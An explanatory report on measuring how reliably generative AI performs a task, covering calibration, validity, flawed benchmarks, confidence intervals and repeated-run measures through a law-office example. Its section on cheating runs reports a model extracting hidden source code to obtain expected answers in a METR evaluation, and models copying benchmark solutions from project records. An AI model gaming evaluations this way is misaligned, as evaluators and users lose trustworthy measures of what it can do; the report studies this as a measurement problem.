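# Estimating how reliably generative AI performs a given task when few outcomes are known

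## What a task-level estimate says that confidence in one answer does not

A generative AI system is a program that produces text, code or images in response to an instruction. The best known use large language models, which generate text piece by piece, partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different answers on different runs. Task-level reliability is the probability that a system succeeds at a stated kind of work under stated conditions of use. Anyone thinking of giving work to the system needs a decent estimate of this probability to decide whether to use it for that work and how much human checking to pay for.

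Lawyers in the United States already have to consider how reliable an AI tool is for a particular task. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, sets no single amount of independent review because the amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task that it performs", as quoted in The Bar Examiner. Reviewing documents calls for more checking than generating ideas. According to Law Week Colorado's *ABA Warns Attorneys About AI Disclosures in New Ethics Opinion*, the committee also suggests that lawyers start with small tests and verify accuracy in stages, which in effect means estimating a tool's success rate before relying on it.

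A task's success rate can determine whether its outputs are worth checking. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches every error, and a missed error costs $200 on average. Leaving outputs unchecked then costs an average of (1 − R) × $200 per case, where R is the success rate, so checking everything is cheaper whenever R is below 95%. Estimates of 90% and 98% lead to opposite policies, and an estimate too vague to tell them apart is little help in choosing. Whether a success rate is acceptable also depends on how much autonomy the system has. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent (a system that acts through software tools) with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

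### One output, one case, one task

A hypothetical law office wants a language model to work through its commercial leases. Task A is to extract the notice period, which is how far in advance a tenant must say they are leaving. Task B is to summarise the tenant's repair duties. Each lease is a case. A run is one attempt by the model at one lease, and it produces one output. The outcome is whether that output meets the success criterion, which is the office's rule for what counts as right.

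The office might want any of three probabilities. Output-level confidence is the probability that one particular output y, already on the screen, is correct for lease x. It is really a statement about somebody's information, since the output is by then either right or wrong. The case-level success rate concerns the lease and the model before any particular output exists. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define it as follows, in slightly different notation:

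r(x) = P[C(x, y) = 1], where y is a random output of the system on case x

Here C(x, y) is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. In words: run the model on the same lease again and again, and r(x) is the share of runs that succeed. Task-level reliability is the average of these rates over the cases of the task:

R(T) = E[r(x)], where x is a random case from task T

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes between two probabilities, one about an output and one about a case. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to getting a question right, without reference to a particular answer. The study compared P(IK) with the fraction of sampled answers that were right, which is an estimate of r(x).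 Neither probability is R(T), although averaging P(IK) over enough cases would give R(T) if the values were correct.

A single outcome can be a poor guide to r(x). Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three fairly small open models, which still leaves a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points when r(x) is 0.7. When one of the models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, answered a set of trivia questions, success rates ranged from 0 to 1 both among questions whose single graded answer was wrong and among those whose single graded answer was right. Single outcomes were closer to the estimated r(x) on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the mean squared difference between the two ranged from 0.024 to 0.054 depending on the model. The squared difference is 0.25 for a problem that a model solves half the time, so a mean of 0.054 is about what would result if the model solved a fifth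 of the problems half the time and always or never solved each of the others.

Single outcomes are still useful for estimating R(T). One run on one lease is weak evidence of how reliably the AI handles that lease, but random variation between runs averages out over many randomly chosen leases.

Most research has looked at uncertainty in single outputs. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier work that quantified uncertainty for whole tasks, at least for predictions where the input does not determine the answer, such as predicting a person's income from their survey responses. They also found that performance varied widely between tasks on the same table of data. This suggests caution about trusting the model with Task B because it did well at Task A on the same leases. However, they tested models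 that are now old (GPT-4o and three smaller ones), and predicting a column in a table is not much like reading a contract.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an output is correct. Scores are calibrated to the extent that they match observed frequencies. For example, if 50 extracted notice periods each have a score of 0.8, about 40 should be right.

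Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch between scores and accuracy in one number. The analyst sorts outputs into bins of similar score, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the mean score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose one bin holds 60 outputs with a score of 0.95, of which 48 are right (0.80), and another holds 40 outputs with a score of 0.70, of which 26 are right (0.65). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. An ECE of zero means that the mean score equals the share correct in every bin. The value depends partly on how the outputs are binned. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other analysts use bins of equal width.

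Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if three correct outputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, five of the six pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would not change AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

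The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For the same five outputs, it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.19. Lower is better, and scoring every output 0.5 gives 0.25. Both calibration and discrimination affect the Brier score.

When a model's outputs vary between runs, the expected Brier score has a floor above zero, so a confidence score that is exactly right for every case can still look mediocre. If the model gets the repair summary right on 70% of its runs on some lease, a confidence score of 0.7 is exactly right for that lease. Yet its expected Brier score against a single outcome is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected Brier score against single outputs equals the squared error against r(x) plus the run-to-run variance, r(x)(1 − r(x)), each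 averaged over the cases.

### How the two come apart

Suppose the office runs the model once per task on each of 100 leases, and 90 notice periods and 70 repair summaries are correct, for a total of 160 correct outputs out of 200. Here are three ways of scoring those outputs, with a separate bin for each distinct score.

| Score | On correct outputs | On wrong outputs | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
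| Flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Low but ordered | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Informative | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which outputs to check. With the low but ordered score, a lawyer who reads the 40 lowest-scoring outputs finds every error, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will think that the model usually fails. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a good ranking is enough for selective automation, such as accepting the top half of outputs and sending the rest to a person. Yet the flat score does better than the low but ordered one on the Brier score, which is the wrong result for an office that mainly wants to know which outputs its reviewer should check.

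A score that is calibrated over a pool of tasks may still be miscalibrated on each task. The flat score looks much better for the decision about whole tasks because it equals the success rate over both tasks combined, 0.80. But on these counts R is 0.90 for Task A and 0.70 for Task B, so the flat score is ten points too low for Task A and ten points too high for Task B, and its ECE within each task is 0.10.

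Pooling tasks can also inflate measured discrimination. If every Task A output gets a score of 0.90 and every Task B output gets 0.70, the pooled AUROC is 0.66, even though the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either task.

Real systems show both kinds of mismatch. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each to rate its confidence after finishing an item. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a customer-service benchmark, which had only 26 items after faulty ones were removed. It did not generally improve on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant problems, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Ren and colleagues found the opposite combination in their table-prediction problems, where the models' probabilities often ranked people or records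 usefully but were consistently too high or too low. The median ECE for GPT-4o-mini was 0.24.

If confidence scores are calibrated on a task, their average equals the task's success rate, R(T), and nobody has to grade any answers. But checking calibration on Task B requires outcomes from Task B, which the office does not have.

### Two meanings of "reliability"

The US standards body NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to do what is required, without failing, for a set time and under set conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test set) measures only capability.

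R(T) is a measure of this kind, but it counts cases instead of hours. If R = 0.90 and failures are independent, the chance of handling 20 leases without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition transfers to AI agents yet, because an agent may encounter web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, which leaves no fixed distribution of demands to average over. This objection applies less to the law office, which can list its leases.

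In psychometrics, the science of mental and educational testing, "reliability" means consistency. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, likewise defines reliability as the stability of scores across repeated measurements. In this sense, reliability is a property of the office's test rather than of the model. A test that returns 90% every time is reliable even if its answer key is wrong. It has construct validity if the 90% captures what the office means by success.

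"Reliability" has a looser meaning in AI than in either tradition. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and varies between industries. Rabanser and colleagues use it for a set of properties (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) that they deliberately separate from the success rate. A vendor who calls a system "reliable" may therefore not be claiming anything about R(T).

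### One average, two patterns of failure

The difference between consistency and success matters most when a model fails the same way every time. Suppose a later amendment changes the notice period in all ten leases the model got wrong, and the model always returns the figure from the original clause. Then r(x) is 1 for the 90 plain leases and 0 for the ten amended ones. A second model with r(x) = 0.9 on every lease would have the same R of 0.90.

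*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of outcomes into differences between questions and differences between answers to the same question. Both models here have a total variance of 0.09, but the first model's comes entirely from differences between leases, and the rival's from differences between runs on the same lease. A single percentage from one run per lease cannot separate the two sources, but repeated runs on each lease can, as can a breakdown by lease type if the type was recorded.

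The office should treat the two models differently. A lawyer who reads the ten amended leases removes all of the first model's errors, while reading any ten leases catches one of the rival's errors on average. Rabanser and colleagues prefer failures on a fixed, identifiable subset because they permit targeted repairs and guardrails. That advantage depends largely on someone identifying the subset. If nobody has noticed what the ten leases have in common, running the model again produces the same wrong answer, and the agreement between runs looks like a reason to trust it.

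The fixed pattern also makes the first model's average depend on the share of leases that have been amended. If the office takes on a landlord who has amended 40% of his leases, the same model's success rate on that portfolio is 60%, while the rival's stays at 90%.

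## Defining the task and what counts as success

The success rate fell from 90% to 60% only because the mix of leases changed. A different prompt or a stricter definition of a correct answer could have changed it by as much. So before counting anything, the office has to decide which leases the task covers and in what proportions, how it will run the model, what counts as a success, and who or what will judge each output.

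### Cases and conditions of use

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the kind of measurement problem social scientists face. An evaluator has to specify a population (the full set of cases the result should apply to) and a sampling design (the procedure for choosing cases from it). The office's population might be every commercial lease it expects to handle next year. A folder of leases that a partner already has is easier to get, but it may well contain too few amended or badly scanned ones.

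If the office sorts its leases into types, task-level reliability is a weighted average of the success rates on each type:

R(T) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Here wⱼ is the share of the task's leases that belong to type j, and Rⱼ is the success rate on that type. The office can therefore test extra leases of a rare type and correct for it afterwards. The model that always fails on amended leases scores 50% on a test set of 50 plain and 50 amended leases, but with the office's real shares, R(T) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

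Published benchmarks rarely draw their items at random from a defined range of possible items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% did this for any of their items. Another finding was that 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets and a further 27.0% relied on them in part. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would do with larger ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

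A success rate also applies only to a specific model version, prompt, set of tools and amount of human help. For example, telling the model to look for amendments might fix most of the ten failures. The amount of human help is the easiest of these conditions to leave vague. If the model gets 70 of 100 repair summaries right, then corrects 15 of the other 30 after a lawyer comments on them, the success rate is 70% for the model alone and 85% for the model with a lawyer's help.

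### The success criterion and who applies it

The right answer for Task A is usually a length of time, but a lease can have one notice period for an early break and another for the end of the term. Some leases have none, so the office must decide whether "none stated" can be a correct output. Task B leaves much more room for interpretation. A summary might pass under one rule if it includes every repair duty, assigns each to the right party and adds nothing, and under another if a supervising lawyer would send it to the client unedited. The same 100 summaries could easily score 70% under the first rule and 45% under the second.

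To apply the rule, the office can have a program compare notice periods with an answer key, have a lawyer read the summaries, or use a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an output is a success. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching against a reference answer for at least some items, 17.1% used judge models and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but it marks "6 months" wrong when the key has "six months", unless someone has allowed for the difference. Strict format requirements can also cause correct answers to fail. If the office's software can't read an answer in the wrong format, it makes sense to count that answer as a failure. Otherwise, failing it means the office is partly measuring formatting when it wanted to measure reading.

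### Construct validity

Construct validity is the match between the office's percentage and what the office means by success. The concept comes from psychological testing. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955 for attributes, such as personality traits, that nobody can observe directly and that have no fully accepted standard to check a test against. Testers therefore have to support their reading of the scores with many pieces of evidence about how the scores behave. Samuel Messick, writing in 1995, treated validity as dependent on how people interpret and use a score, including the consequences of using it. On that view, a 90% that is valid for one decision can be invalid for another.

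*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI by starting from the claim being made. Some claims are about directly measurable things, such as accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook. Others are about constructs, which are abstract qualities such as mathematical reasoning. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence for the claim about the textbook but weak evidence that a model reasons like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. "Extracts notice periods correctly from our leases" is close to something directly measurable, "understands contracts" is a construct, and "writes good repair summaries" is somewhere in between.

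Wallach and colleagues use four levels to get from a construct to a number, which they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. For Task B, the background concept is everything people might mean by a good summary. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "every repair duty, assigned to the right party, with nothing added". The measurement instrument is the office's checklist and the lawyer who applies it, and the measurement is 70 out of 100. I find these levels useful mainly because they separate two kinds of argument.

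Lawyers who disagree about the definition need to discuss what clients want, while those who accept it but distrust the checklist need to fix the checklist.

Salaudeen and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for validity, four of which matter most for the leases. In their list, "criterion" means an outside standard, not the office's own success criterion. Predictive evidence is criterion evidence that arrives later.

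| Evidence | Question | Task A: notice periods | Task B: repair summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | The test set includes amended and badly scanned leases | The checklist includes duties outside the main repair clause |
| Criterion | Do results match a standard people already trust? | The answer key matches a senior lawyer's own reading of 30 leases | Paralegals' grades match a senior lawyer's full review |
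| Predictive | Do results forecast what happens later? | The extracted periods hold up when tenants give notice | Summaries that passed lead to fewer disputes |
| Convergent | Do different measures of the same thing agree? | Program and paralegal find the same lease types hard | Summaries with high checklist scores need fewer edits |

Criterion and predictive evidence both depend on outcomes, so they are the first kinds of validity evidence to be lost when outcomes are missing. Benchmark authors often don't gather evidence of validity even when they have outcomes. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

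### Passing the tests and getting merged

Software offers good evidence of how much the success criterion matters, because people can grade the same code by running automated tests on it or by asking whether the maintainers responsible for a project's code would merge it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the two criteria twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR ran tests that the agent could not see and that the human authors had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 percentage points). METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none fit to merge without changes.

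Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the comparison between the two criteria is based on very little code. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do what the issue required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than a lot of software needs.

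The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

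The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI patches with human ones, but the unadjusted one is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many patches will need more work.

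Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others only had poor style. Someone who needs a script to run once might count the patches with poor style as successes. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompts might have helped.

### When the answer key is wrong

METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When METR checked patches for 27 issues, it found an exception on only one issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports much worse problems with the same benchmark. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. It concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in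 the tests or the problem description.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the description left out. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not ask for. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI audited problems that a model was failing, and such a flaw affects the score only when a model submits a correct solution that fails the test.

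About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved only the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But some models had an unfair advantage on the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it recalled a required parameter from the software's release notes. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. Benchmark scores were therefore affected by both the flawed problems, which lowered them, and memorization, which raised them.

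OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Some flaws lower scores and others raise them, so adding or subtracting 30 points would not correct a published score.

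The law office could easily make the same mistake by grading Task A against a database of notice periods that a paralegal typed in from the original leases without checking for amendments. The model that ignores amendments would score 100%, and a model that read every lease correctly would score 90%.

### Counting runs that cheated

SWE-bench Pro also let some models copy solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An evaluator has to decide how to count such runs, and that decision can affect the measured success rate more than anything else.

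METR (2026) met an extreme case in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

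| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompt and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

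A smaller example shows what each rule assumes. Suppose the office leaves its answer key in a folder the model can search. Out of 100 leases, the model reads 60 correctly, gets 20 wrong and copies the other 20 answers from the key. Its success rate is 60% if copying counts as failure, 75% if the office drops those leases, and 80% if copying counts as success. New leases will come without a key, so the office wants to know how the model would have done without one. That rate is between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the 20 it could have read correctly. The 75% figure is right only if the copied leases were about as easy as the rest, which is doubtful if the model copies when it gets stuck. METR had a similar difficulty, because discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

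### When competent judges disagree

More careful work would fix a bad answer key or an unguarded folder, but it may not settle whether a repair summary is good enough, because experts may reasonably disagree. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tutoring, where one expert may see a hint as useful support and another, with an equally defensible view of teaching, may see it as giving away the answer.

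Researchers often summarise agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two lawyers each accept 90 of the 100 repair summaries and agree on 84 of the verdicts. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, which is very low. Both lawyers would put the success rate at 90%, but only two of the 10 summaries each lawyer rejected are the same.

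Thomas and colleagues recommend using low agreement to find unclear definitions. For example, if one lawyer counts a duty to redecorate as a repair duty and the other doesn't, the office can settle the point and grade again. But high agreement doesn't prove that the grades are valid. If two lawyers read only the main repair clause, they will agree on how to grade a summary that misses a duty in a schedule at the back.

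Some disagreement will remain. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct. They distinguish disagreement caused by real differences in interpretation, by lapses of attention, and by making raters choose a single option. A lawyer who thinks a summary could reasonably pass or fail still has to tick one box. If such lawyers usually tick "pass" and a judge model usually ticks "fail", they will seem to disagree about the summary when they differ only in how they break ties. Letting raters tick both boxes reveals this.

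The rating method can affect which judge model an evaluator picks. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The usual method compares a judge's ratings with a single "correct" human rating per item. The judge that looked best by this method performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable rating. People often disagree about what is toxic, so the gap could be much smaller for repair summaries.

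Defining success on an indeterminate task requires a rule for combining opinions. Suppose every lawyer in the office would accept 50 of the 100 summaries, 60% of the lawyers would accept each of another 30, and nobody would accept the last 20. The chance that a randomly chosen lawyer accepts a randomly chosen summary is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 68%. If success means most lawyers would accept the summary, the rate is 80%, and if it means all of them would, the rate is 50%. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision. The 68% figure suits an office where summaries go to whichever lawyer is free, but if one partner signs off on all of them, the outcome to count is that partner's verdict.

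## Estimating reliability by counting outcomes

Once the office has a success criterion, it can estimate R(T) by counting successes. It draws leases at random from the range the task covers, runs the model on each one exactly as it would in daily use, grades every output, and reports the share of successes with an interval around it. It can't drop leases that are hard to grade, because the model may succeed on them at a different rate. It also can't change the prompt partway through. If failures on some leases lead to a new prompt, the office needs fresh leases to test that prompt fairly, because the old ones helped shape it.

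### The interval around a rate

Suppose the model gets 47 of 50 notice periods right, which is 94%. Another 50 leases might have given 90% or 98%, so the office needs a range of success rates that fit what it saw. The 95% Wilson interval contains every rate R for which

|p − R| ≤ 1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of leases, and the square root is the standard error that p would have if the true rate were R. For 47 successes in 50, the interval runs from about 84% to 98%. With the costs assumed earlier, checking everything is worthwhile whenever R is below 95%. The interval includes values above and below 95%, so these 50 outcomes don't show whether checking everything is worthwhile. If the model got 98% of leases right, the office would need just over 200 leases for the bottom of the interval to exceed 95%.

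Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which assumes that the observed rate p follows a normal distribution and uses it in place of the true rate. For 47 successes in 50, it gives 87% to 101%. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is too high. For 50 successes in 50, it gives 100% to 100%, which implies that the model never fails, while the Wilson interval gives 93% to 100%. Good models often get perfect scores. A model with a true success rate of 98% gets all 50 leases right 36% of the time, and whenever it does, the simple interval excludes the true rate.

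In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated tests with known success rates to measure the problem. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the simple formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed outcomes, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals did well, and so did Bayesian intervals that initially treat every success rate as equally likely. For the 50 leases, the Bayesian interval is also about 84% to 98%.

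### What a claim of 99% takes

A vendor might want to tell the office that its system is at least 99% reliable. Suppose the true rate were exactly 99%. The chance of n successes in a row would then be 0.99ⁿ, and for any lower rate it would be smaller still. The vendor can rule out rates below 99% with 95% confidence once an unbroken run would have been a 5% event or rarer:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

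So the claim takes 299 outcomes without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 473.

| Reliability claimed with 95% confidence | Outcomes needed with no failures | Outcomes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The vendor has to choose a row and a column before testing. Someone who plans on 299 outcomes, sees a failure and continues to 473 has given the system two chances to pass. Good systems also often fail the test. One with a true success rate of 99.5% completes 299 cases without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% does so 74% of the time.

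All of these numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent. If 300 leases come from 30 landlords who each reuse one form, the model may read all ten of a landlord's leases correctly or none of them, and the test then gives little more information than 30 independent outcomes would. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard statistical adjustment for such clusters also gives unreliable intervals when samples are small. They favour a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

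### More leases or more runs

Running the model several times on each lease looks like a cheap way to collect outcomes. How much it helps depends on how the variance splits between cases and runs. Let V_case be the variance of r(x) between cases, and let V_run be the average run-to-run variance, r(x)(1 − r(x)). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the estimated rate from M independently drawn cases with N runs each:

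Var = (V_case + V_run / N) / M

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra cases shrink both. Compare two tasks with the same 80% success rate:

| | Every case succeeds 80% of the time | 80% of cases always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| V_case | 0 | 0.16 |
| V_run | 0.16 | 0 |
| Standard error, 50 cases run once | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Standard error, 50 cases run four times | 2.8 points | 5.7 points |
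| Chance that four runs on one case all succeed | 41% | 80% |

In the second task, the office learns nothing about R(T) from the 150 extra runs, because each one repeats an outcome it already has. Treating all 200 outcomes as independent would wrongly halve the reported error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a milder case, with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks whose success rates they drew at random between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5.

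Real agents usually fall between the two columns. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) summarises the mix with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a value of 0.78 for Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks, where scores had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. By the formula above, going from one run per task to five would cut the standard error of the mean score from 4.6 points to 4.2. Using those 435 runs on 435 different tasks instead would cut it to 2.1.

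If every graded output costs the same, running the model once on each of many leases gives the best estimate of R(T) for a given budget. Repeated runs on the same lease make more sense when working out the right answer is the expensive part, since a paralegal who has done that for a lease can grade five outputs almost as quickly as one. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out which cases the model handles inconsistently.

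Run-to-run noise can matter even on a large benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models. The score from a single run per issue varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. That variation is as large as many reported improvements, and it excludes the uncertainty from choosing these 500 issues rather than others. Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, did not remove the noise. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the noise that remains at this setting to factors such as rounding differences and server load.

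### All k runs

The last row of the comparison above is an example of a measure that researchers write as pass^k. It is the probability that k independent runs on the same case all succeed, averaged over cases:

pass^k = E[r(x)ᵏ]

With k = 1 this is just R(T). Its optimistic counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each case n times, counts the c successes, computes

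C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and averages the result over cases. C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successful ones, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if four of five runs on a lease succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, and the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed rate would give 0.64. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average, because it in effect lets a run be paired with itself.

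The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the company Sierra in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, and looks up and changes records in a database while following a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies include all the required information. As the paper acknowledges, a run can pass this check even if the agent broke a rule, such as by processing a return before the customer had confirmed it. The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the 115 shop tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25%.

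That drop became a well-known illustration of how inconsistent agents are. But if the agent had the same 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The result therefore implies that the agent was inconsistent within tasks and that its success rate also varied widely between them, with some tasks completed nearly every time.

By 2026 the best models were far better than GPT-4o, but several were still inconsistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim.

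| Model | Share of single runs that succeeded | Share of tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

About 70% of Claude Opus 5's successes came from tasks that it completed in all 20 attempts, compared with about 30% for Kimi-K3. A model with a 95% chance of completing a task on each attempt has only a 36% chance of completing it 20 times out of 20, so scores for different values of k are not comparable.

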